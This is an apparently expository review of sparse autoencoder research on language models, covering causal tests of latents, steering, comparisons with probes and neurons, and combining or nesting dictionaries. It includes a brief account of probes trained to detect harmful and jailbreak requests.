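### The right direction, but no activity

Researchers often judge whether an SAE has found a concept by how closely the nearest decoder direction matches the concept's direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether latents that pass this comparison have any effect. Bal mostly studied a tiny artificial network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. Bal trained 128-latent TopK SAEs on this network, presented each feature alone, set the matching latent to zero and measured how the network's output changed.

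In the better of two SAEs, every feature had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. But two of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present, so removing them changed nothing, even though their cosines were above 0.999. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 matches were inert in this way. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 77%, which comes from an earlier run. It counts 17 of 22 nearest matches in the poor SAE, and only one of the 17 had a cosine of at least 0.90.)

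The near-perfect matches failed because the network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, d and −d, and the SAE learned only one latent for each pair. When the activation is −d, the encoder computes d · (−d) = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The comparison ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the latent as a match for both features. Keeping the sign would have revealed the problem without any experiment.

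The silent latents could still be used to steer features they were useless for detecting. When Bal pushed the activation along −d, the feature stored there became stronger and changed 200 to 300 times as much as the average other feature.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, each defined by a few example prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common such failures are in language models.

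### Predicting errors without driving them

A latent that fires at the right moment may accompany a behaviour without causing it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that signal wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models, using eight question sets. Given one wrong and one right answer, a classifier using only the latents active at the end of the prompt picked out the wrong one about 71.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

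Many of the predictive latents tracked the format of the question, such as the letter of the correct option or the order of the answers. The researchers filtered these out and kept 55 candidates. They then edited one latent at a time by setting it to zero or to its average, or by raising it. They measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter. As a control, they made the same edits to randomly chosen latents that were active on the test questions.

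| Edited text | Latents | Edits | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Final token | Selected | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Final token | Random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |

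At tokens in the question and the options, the selected latents moved the margin more than random ones did. They also corrected a larger share of the wrong answers, 0.19% against 0.06%. But they made 36 right answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones, and the direction of their effect was not stable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers. At the final token, random latents had the larger effect.

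The selected latents have some influence on the answer, but editing them does not reliably turn errors on or off. The evidence of influence is modest because the random latents did not exactly match the selected ones in how often they fired or in the size of the edit. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edit, a clear difference remained for the options but not for the question. An error may also depend on many latents at once, in which case editing one would do little even if it was part of the cause.

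### Apparent suppression of personal data

An edit can produce exactly the predicted change and still tell us little about the latent. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, fine-tuned three language models on invented medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. At three layers of each model, they looked for the latent whose suppression made each type of data least likely to appear in the output. This gave 36 cases. The edit subtracts twice the latent's contribution:

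h′ = h − 2 z d

Here h is the activation, z is the latent's strength and d is its decoder direction.

In 17 of the 36 cases, the average log-probability of the private tokens fell by at least 0.3, which cuts each token's probability by roughly a quarter. These edits worked by the usual standard. Lee and colleagues then made changes of the same size, at the same tokens, in random directions. If editing the selected latent lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and a random change lowers it by 0.5, most of the apparent suppression comes from disturbing the model rather than from the choice of latent.

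A case passed only if the selected latent's effect was at least five times the random one and the private tokens fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. One case passed. When the threshold was twice the random effect, three cases passed.

The successful case was a latent for names in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. None of 20 other latents from the same SAE had a comparable effect, and the model's accuracy on three question-answering tests changed by at most one point. Single latents can therefore have specific effects that a strict test can detect. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, however, all 20 other latents tested suppressed names more than the selected latent did. That edit and a similar one in Qwen3 8B also lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points, so the models may have reproduced less private data only because they were working badly.

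The choice of control also affects whether a latent's effect looks special. In an early layer of Llama, the selected latent for names had a larger effect than random directions, but 14 of 20 other latents had an even larger effect. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the model's normal activations and may have little effect on later layers. Directions from the same dictionary have been fitted to those activations, so they are a harder and fairer comparison. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs are a similar control for a whole dictionary, but they can't show whether a particular latent is special.

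Lee and colleagues chose their latents by how much each one lowered the log-probability, and then judged them partly by the same measure. In a second experiment, they therefore chose latents by how often they fired just before the private data. They set each latent to zero and measured how much of the model's memory of the data remained. For 146 of 150 latents, the amount remaining was within a factor of two of the amount left after a random change. This criterion is coarse, because if the random change left the memory intact, zeroing a latent could remove almost half of it and still count as no better than random.

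These experiments changed one latent at a time in models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so changing several latents together might work where changing one did not.

### Steering in different contexts

Steering tests a label in the opposite way, by adding a latent and checking whether the concept appears. Jedryszek and Crook drew 300 random latents from each of their SAEs and added each one's direction, multiplied by five, to the activations while the model responded to three prompts. GPT-5.1 then rated from 1 to 5 whether the steered text was less or more related to the label than unsteered text, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success. This comparison shows whether the output moves towards the label, but showing that the effect is specific to the latent also requires a comparison with text steered by an unrelated latent at the same strength.

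Steering that works on a few prompts may not work on others. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested steering on Llama 3.1 in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Lee and colleagues summarise the effects as fragile and dependent on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, describes two separate problems: the same edit can act inconsistently in different contexts, and it can disturb unrelated features. Duan proposes predicting both from statistics about the latent before steering with it.

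We should expect some inconsistency in a latent's effects because later layers are nonlinear. Pushing activations by the same amount along the latent's direction may switch a later neuron on in one context but leave it below its threshold in another, even though the latent's label is the same in both.

More interpretable SAEs may still be somewhat better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found some correlation between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers. But a correlation across SAEs doesn't show whether a particular latent will do what its label suggests in the context where someone wants to use it.

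## Do probes, prompts and raw neurons do as well?

A latent with an accurate label and a real effect on the model may still not be worth looking up if an easier method does the same job better. Tests that compare SAEs only with each other cannot show whether this is the case. Someone who wants to detect or change a concept can also train a small classifier on the activations, write an instruction into the prompt, or work directly with the model's neurons.

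These comparisons also help show whether an atlas is sufficient. If a simple classifier finds a direction that identifies harmful requests and no small group of latents does nearly as well, the atlas lacks an entry its users need.

### Finding a direction from examples

The usual rivals to an SAE start from texts that someone has sorted into those with the concept and those without. A linear probe learns weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high when the activation x comes from a text with the concept. The difference of means needs no training:

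w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

If texts about baseball have the average activation (2, 1) and other texts have (0, 1), then the difference is w = (2, 0). A researcher can detect baseball in an activation x by computing w·x, or steer the model towards it by adding a multiple of w to x.

An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain information about a concept, such as baseball, that the activation lacks. A probe on the code can therefore outperform a probe on the activation only if the code makes the concept easier to learn. This is plausible when training examples are few or unreliable. With only twenty training texts, a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns, while a probe on a handful of relevant latents is less likely to because it has fewer weights.

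### A contest over 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. They trained sparse probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents each. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers.

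Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helps a simulated practitioner, who picks a method for each dataset by its score on validation examples and only then applies it to the test data. This avoids the bias toward SAEs that would come from trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes among the options.

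Under harder conditions, SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. In the label-flipping test, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because corrupted validation labels can't be used to choose a method reliably.

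They also tested eight probes on data that differed from the training data, such as translated texts. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A latent that responds to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

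Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes went from winning on about 2% of them to winning on 20%. They then let the baseline use the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 9%. Their post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes this as a pattern: "when we tried hard to find a strong baseline method, the improvements would disappear".

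One latent appeared to have an advantage over logistic regression. It fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labeled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the original labels. On the sentences whose labels were contradicted, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

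### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, chose a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak (added text meant to trick the model into complying). They also used harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The training set had 4,046 prompts. To test whether the probes generalised, they used another 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks.

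The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the new ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

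They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which uses every latent. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activation, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. This result is more informative about an atlas because it doesn't depend on how the researchers selected latents. The dictionary had left out part of what a linear probe needs to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

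It is less clear why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple concept, in which case even a perfect list of atomic features might need many entries to express it. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly, or not at all. Smith and colleagues think several of these explanations are partly right. They say they are no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data.

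The Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after these experiments and similar results elsewhere, though it kept SAEs as a tool. This project and the study of 113 datasets are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

### Steering by prompt, by direction and by latent

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on both detection and steering. It took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. There were 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote example texts for each concept, and the methods that need training data got 144 examples per concept. The detection test included hard cases in which a word related to the concept appears in another sense.

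For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero. Steering strength matters a great deal, so Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept on half of the instructions and used the other half for scoring. The table shows averages over the four layers.

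| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect and steer at the same time.

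The SAE's poor detection score comes mostly from its feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored these labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the difference of means. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but the atlas's labels identified the wrong latent. However, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the better latents did not need to capture anything subtle to score this well.

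Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The gap was wider for linear probes, which had nearly the best detection score but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that detects a concept well may not be good for steering the model toward it. The simple baselines are therefore not uniformly better than SAEs. Of the methods that add a fixed direction, only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning.

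Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrates SAEs because of those labels. They relabelled Gemma Scope latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent received a tag if it fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They then filtered the candidates by how strongly each latent promotes related words in the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting. Removing the output filter made only a modest difference, so latents that tracked a topic closely also tended to steer the output toward it.

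This comparison favours the SAE in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the latents that best matched a popular topic, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled labels of all kinds. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on Neuronpedia's labels, which suggests that the topics were easier. LoRA's score comes from the original concepts, so it might have improved on the new topics too. The result shows that better labels can make many latents much more useful for steering, but not that an SAE would beat a difference of means computed from the same tagged posts.

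### Known and unknown concepts

In all of these tests, the researchers named a concept and then looked for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of the concept. An SAE provides thousands of candidates, and a researcher can select those that predict whatever needs explaining. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not rule out SAEs for known concepts, where they see increasingly positive results. Three of the five also developed the theory of atomic features.

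One of their examples is a study of which news headlines attract readers. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using the embeddings without an SAE, asking a language model for ideas, or older methods such as topic models. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

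A latent can also be useful for discovery even if it makes too many errors to be a good detector. Suppose a latent for surprise fires on only 60% of surprising headlines. A monitor that relied on it would miss the other 40%, but a researcher only needs it to suggest surprise as something to test. The researcher can then have every headline checked for surprise and measure the effect without using the latent again.

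The headline experiment compares an SAE with other methods, so it is good evidence that an SAE can generate hypotheses about texts. It doesn't show how a language model works, because it used the embeddings only to summarize the headlines. For evidence about how models work, Peng, Movva and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and others at Anthropic, who used a relative of SAEs to examine how a model writes a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed the model's activations confirmed it. But Peng, Movva and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler method for this study.

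The evidence is mixed on finding flaws in a dataset, which is also a search for unknown concepts. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this flaw before training their probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's success. They doubt that they would have found the flaw with linear probes alone.

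Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. They used an SAE latent for punctuation to find that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation, so a probe can expose a flaw nobody was looking for. But it combines everything that separates the two classes into one score, while an SAE can list several patterns separately. Ready-made labels on sites like Neuronpedia also make the SAE quicker to use.

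The distinction between known and unknown concepts is therefore a reasonable guide to where an SAE is worth trying, but it doesn't settle whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery. It also supports only the view that an SAE feature atlas is useful, not that the atlas is enough to interpret a model.

### Neurons as a ready-made atlas

A model's own neurons are another source of candidates, and nobody has to train them. Researchers who trace circuits have mostly avoided them in the belief that any behaviour would involve too many neurons to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B. (The two lead authors also led *AxBench*.)

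Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the difference between its scores for the two words measures how well it does so. A circuit here is a small set of units, such as neurons or latents. To test one, the researchers replace all other units of the same kind with their average values and see how much of the preference remains:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − baseline) / (preference of the full model − baseline)

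The baseline is the preference when every unit has its average value. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the baseline is 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9. The researchers also set only the circuit's units to their averages. If the preference drops to 0.2, the same formula gives 0.05, which they call completeness. Confusingly, lower completeness is better, because it means little of the behaviour survives outside the circuit.

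Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes. One was to use the values of an MLP's neurons before a matrix mixes them together, whereas earlier studies had used the MLP's output, after the mixing. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that neurons are natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, whereas nothing ties a concept to the individual coordinates of the output.

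The other change was in how they chose the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance by moving its value step by step from what it would be for "The parent" to what it is for "The parents". At each step it measures how sensitive the verb preference is to the unit, and it averages the results. The estimates are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values, so that what remains is simple enough to need only one calculation. A unit's importance is then

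(change in the unit's value) × (sensitivity of the preference in the simplified model)

This formula needs a correction where the model multiplies two numbers. For 2 × 3 = 6, it would credit each factor with 6, for a total of 12, so RelP halves each credit to bring the total to 6. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits on the real model.

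With both changes, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These circuits are about as sparse as those made of SAE latents. The comparison also favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a unit, which contains everything the dictionary missed. In additional tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons remained competitive with Gemma Scope latents.

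Shen's clinical-trial study seems to contradict this, since SAE latents detected far more expert attributes than single "neurons" did. But those "neurons" were probably mixed coordinates of the kind that also did badly in Arora and colleagues' experiment. Shen tested 4,096 of them, which matches the width of the residual stream and of the MLP's output in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas each MLP in that model has 14,336 neurons.

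### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a simple grammatical task, so Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and others had studied the same question in another model and found features for the intermediate step, Texas. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the earlier features, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

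However, the neurons did not form a tidy atlas. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand and excluded 12 others from their circuits. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words that end in "un". Changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

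Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons have only one meaning, since a neuron that helps with agreement could do something unrelated in other texts. Cammarata's audits and Shone and Dunlap's study of what neurons add to the output both suggest that neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts. If so, a label that fits a neuron in one circuit is more likely to fit elsewhere. But Cammarata's audits were preliminary and covered a different model, so the result may not hold for Llama.

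Neurons meet two of the four requirements for a sufficient atlas almost automatically. A given model has only one set of neurons, which doesn't depend on an SAE's random seed, and the model certainly computes with them. Neurons also reproduce the MLP's output exactly, but they cover only the MLPs. A concept that the model assembles in the residual stream, or moves between tokens by attention, may have no neuron of its own. Neurons are also not guaranteed to be atomic, and their boundaries can be odd, as with the neuron that responds mainly to Houston.

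### Two explanations of one behaviour

If neurons and latents explain the same behaviour equally well, they may be two descriptions of one mechanism. Suppose a model's preference for "are" is h₁ + h₂, the sum of two neurons' activations. The first neuron fires at strength 1 when the subject is several people, and the second does so when the subject is several things. An SAE might learn one latent for plural subjects, with the direction (1, 1)/√2.

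After "the athletes", the neurons have the values (1, 0). The latent activates at 1/√2 and reconstructs them as (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs sum to 1, so the latent alone preserves the whole preference. Subtracting its contribution leaves (0.5, −0.5), which sums to 0, so no preference remains. The circuit with one latent and the circuit with two neurons therefore both get perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness.

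The two descriptions still lead to different predictions. Silencing the first neuron would disrupt verb agreement when the subject is people but not when it is things, which nobody could predict from a latent labelled "plural subject". The difference would matter if a later layer also used the first neuron to choose between "who" and "which", because the latent combines people and things, which the model represents separately. If no later layer treated the neurons differently, the latent would be the simpler description and would lose nothing.

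When latents and neurons score equally well on one behaviour, a faithful circuit built from either is weak evidence that its units are the model's true units. One set may still be better for other purposes. To choose between them, researchers would have to look for cases where the two descriptions differ, for example by changing one neuron in a group or testing the same units on another task.

Some conclusions don't depend on whether the units are features or neurons. Both the Anthropic features and the neurons in Llama indicate that a model uses Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin, though the two studies examined different models and so don't directly compare features and neurons in the same network. The claim that a specific latent is how the model represents Texas, however, depends on a particular dictionary.

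## What is gained by combining several dictionaries?

Researchers can train several dictionaries and combine them so that a conclusion doesn't depend on just one. *Merging* all their latents into one larger dictionary raises the chance that the atlas includes a rare latent. *Selecting* only the latents that pass some test, such as recurring in many training runs, produces a dictionary of the usual size and makes the atlas more reproducible. *Translating* matches each latent in one dictionary to its counterpart in another, so that researchers can check a result from one dictionary in the other.

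### Averaging and boosting

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) adapts two methods of combining models from supervised learning, where several models together often predict better than one. Bagging trains SAEs that differ only in their seed and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains SAEs in sequence. The first reconstructs the activations, each later one reconstructs what the earlier ones missed, and the final reconstruction is the sum.

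Suppose the activation is (2, 1). One SAE has a latent with direction d₁ = (1, 0), which fires at 2 and gives the reconstruction (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. An SAE trained from another seed has a latent with direction d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which fires at 2.2 and gives (1.76, 1.32), with an error of 0.16. Averaging the two reconstructions gives (1.88, 0.66), with an error of 0.13, lower than either SAE alone. With boosting, the second SAE would instead receive the first SAE's residual, (0, 1), and if it learned that direction, the sum of the two reconstructions would be exact.

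Each reconstruction is a sum of latents, so averaging the reconstructions produces the same output as one SAE that contains both dictionaries and halves every strength:

½(2d₁) + ½(2.2d₂) = 1·d₁ + 1.1·d₂

Gadgil and colleagues prove this for any number of SAEs and any weights, including boosting, where the weights are all 1. An ensemble of eight SAEs is therefore an atlas with eight times as many entries as a single SAE, and a reader can use it like any other atlas.

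The gain from averaging comes entirely from disagreement between the runs. If m is the average reconstruction, then

‖x − m‖² = average of ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖² − average of ‖x̂ⱼ − m‖²

In the example this is 0.58 − 0.45 = 0.13. Averaging two runs does not remove a mistake that both make. It also weakens anything that only one run has found. In an ensemble of eight, a latent with no counterpart in the other runs contributes an eighth of its original strength, although it still has its own entry in the atlas.

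Boosting has a different limitation, because each new SAE learns only from what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. The SAE whose "lion" latent had absorbed "starts with L" reconstructs "lion" perfectly. The next SAE therefore has nothing to correct, and the "starts with L" latent still doesn't fire on "lion".

### Is an ensemble better than one larger SAE?

Eight SAEs have eight times as many latents as one, so it is fair to compare them with a single SAE of the same total size. Gadgil and colleagues do this on three language models. They matched the larger SAE's L0 to that of the boosted ensemble, but not to that of the bagged one, which they found impractical to match because so many of its latents are active at once.

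| Measure and model | One base SAE | One larger SAE | Bagging, 8 SAEs | Boosting, 8 SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Explained variance, Pythia 160M | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Stability, GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Stability, Pythia 160M | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
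| Stability, Gemma 2 2B | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Boosting reconstructs the activations better than the larger SAE on all three models. Bagging does so only on Gemma.

Gadgil and colleagues measure stability by taking each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent from four other runs and averaging the results. Bagging scores higher than the base SAE on this measure because each latent is compared with eight times as many candidates, so the search finds closer matches. The individual latents are no more reproducible than before, since a bagged ensemble consists of the latents of base SAEs.

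The larger SAE's low stability may partly reflect poor training. A random direction's best match among 100,000 others in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of roughly 0.16, not far below the larger SAE's 0.204, so many of its latents may have hardly moved from their random starting points. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between dictionaries is still close to chance. The larger SAE might therefore do better against the ensembles if it were trained for longer.

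On practical tasks the gains are smaller. Gadgil and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia 70M to classify texts in four datasets by sentiment, programming language, news topic and human language. With the single best latent, bagging had the highest average accuracy on three of the four datasets, but mostly by margins within the statistical uncertainty. With the five best latents, bagging did worse than one base SAE on all four. For programming languages, accuracy was 0.73 with bagging and 0.81 with the base SAE. This is probably because the five best latents in a bagged ensemble are often near-copies of one another, whereas those in a single SAE carry different information.

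Redundancy also makes it harder to remove a concept. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier by deleting 20 latents, bagging did worse than the base SAE for most of the four pairs of professions, presumably because other copies of the same latents remained. Boosting did best on all four. These results come from the SCR test, which Chanin's audit found unreliable.

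Boosting avoids most of the duplication because each SAE is trained on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. In Pythia 160M, the first SAE had a latent for programming words in general, and the last had one for specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". However, the meaning of the later latents depends on what the earlier SAEs captured, so they extend the first dictionary but don't provide an independent check on it.

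### Keeping the latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues used their many GPT-2 runs to build a better dictionary of the original size. They went through the latents of all the SAEs in order and added each one to a pool, unless the pool already contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They then counted how often each pooled latent recurred across runs. They used the 16,384 most frequent to initialise a new SAE, which they trained briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

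The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and a much smaller share of its latents were unstable. Even with a pool from only four runs, most of the selected latents had a high chance of reappearing. A dictionary made from the least frequent latents did worse than one initialized randomly and given the same brief training. Latents chosen at random from the pool worked about as well as the most frequent ones, or slightly worse, so selecting by frequency improves reproducibility more than reconstruction.

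Giving low-variance directions more weight in the reconstruction loss also made the latents from a single run more stable, but it greatly reduced explained variance. Pooling avoided that reduction, though it requires several training runs.

Combining dictionaries hardly changed the benchmark scores. The score for sparse probing with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and the label score from 0.818 to 0.850, while SCR and TPP fell slightly. Judging by the noise levels in Chanin's audit, only the change in the label score is large enough to distinguish from noise.

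A drawback of the selection is that it discards latents that appear in few runs. Suppose a latent has a 5% chance of appearing in any given run. After 20 runs, there is a 64% chance that it has appeared at least once, so a merged dictionary would probably include it, but it would still recur too rarely to survive the selection. If a model's rarest behaviours have the least reproducible latents, this method produces an atlas that is more reliable for common concepts and less complete for rare ones. A mistake that occurs in every run, such as an absorbed case, would also survive the selection.

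It may be possible to select stable latents without retraining the SAE many times. Lim and colleagues' classifier, which combines six statistics from a single run, ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. A classifier fitted on one seed's dictionary worked almost equally well on another's. Fitting the classifier still requires training several SAEs, and it is unclear how well it would work on a different model.

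Another option is to make dictionaries agree during training. According to a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, Marks and colleagues improved TopK SAEs by training two with different seeds together and forcing them to align. This may well produce better latents, but because the training rewards agreement, a match between those two dictionaries is no longer independent evidence that a latent reflects something in the model.

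A recurring latent may also have little to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on Qwen3 4B and a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics. Crosscoders are relatives of SAEs that learn one shared set of latents for two models. The latents specific to one of the two versions recurred across seeds, but in 100 paired tests, removing them did not affect the mathematical task more specifically than a random change of the same size did. A small effect could go undetected in 100 tests, so these latents may still play some part in the task.

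### Several levels of detail in one dictionary

Researchers also train several dictionaries because each size has its own faults. A small dictionary lacks specific concepts, and a large one tends to split or absorb the broad ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several sizes into one SAE. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents, and training requires the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, then 14,336, then 30,720, and finally all of them. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

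L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the sizes m

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

The absorption example shows why this helps. The activation for "lion" is u + v, where u stands for "starts with L" and v for "lion" itself. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the "starts with L" latent. Its squared error on "lion" is 1 if that latent fires, because v is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. An ordinary SAE also has a "lion" latent that can compensate when the "starts with L" latent doesn't fire, but the small dictionary does not.

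With 40 latents active per token, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed about one latent per letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three, but it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

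Matryoshka SAEs are an improvement for anyone who wants both broad and specific entries in one atlas. But the researcher still chooses the dictionary sizes, and the nesting doesn't record which specific latents belong under which broad one. It also doesn't make the dictionary more reproducible, since Song and colleagues found less agreement between Matryoshka SAEs from different seeds than between TopK SAEs. The small inner dictionaries still mix correlated concepts, a problem called hedging. *SAE++* (2026) proves that errors in these dictionaries can carry over to the larger levels, because every larger reconstruction reuses the same latents.

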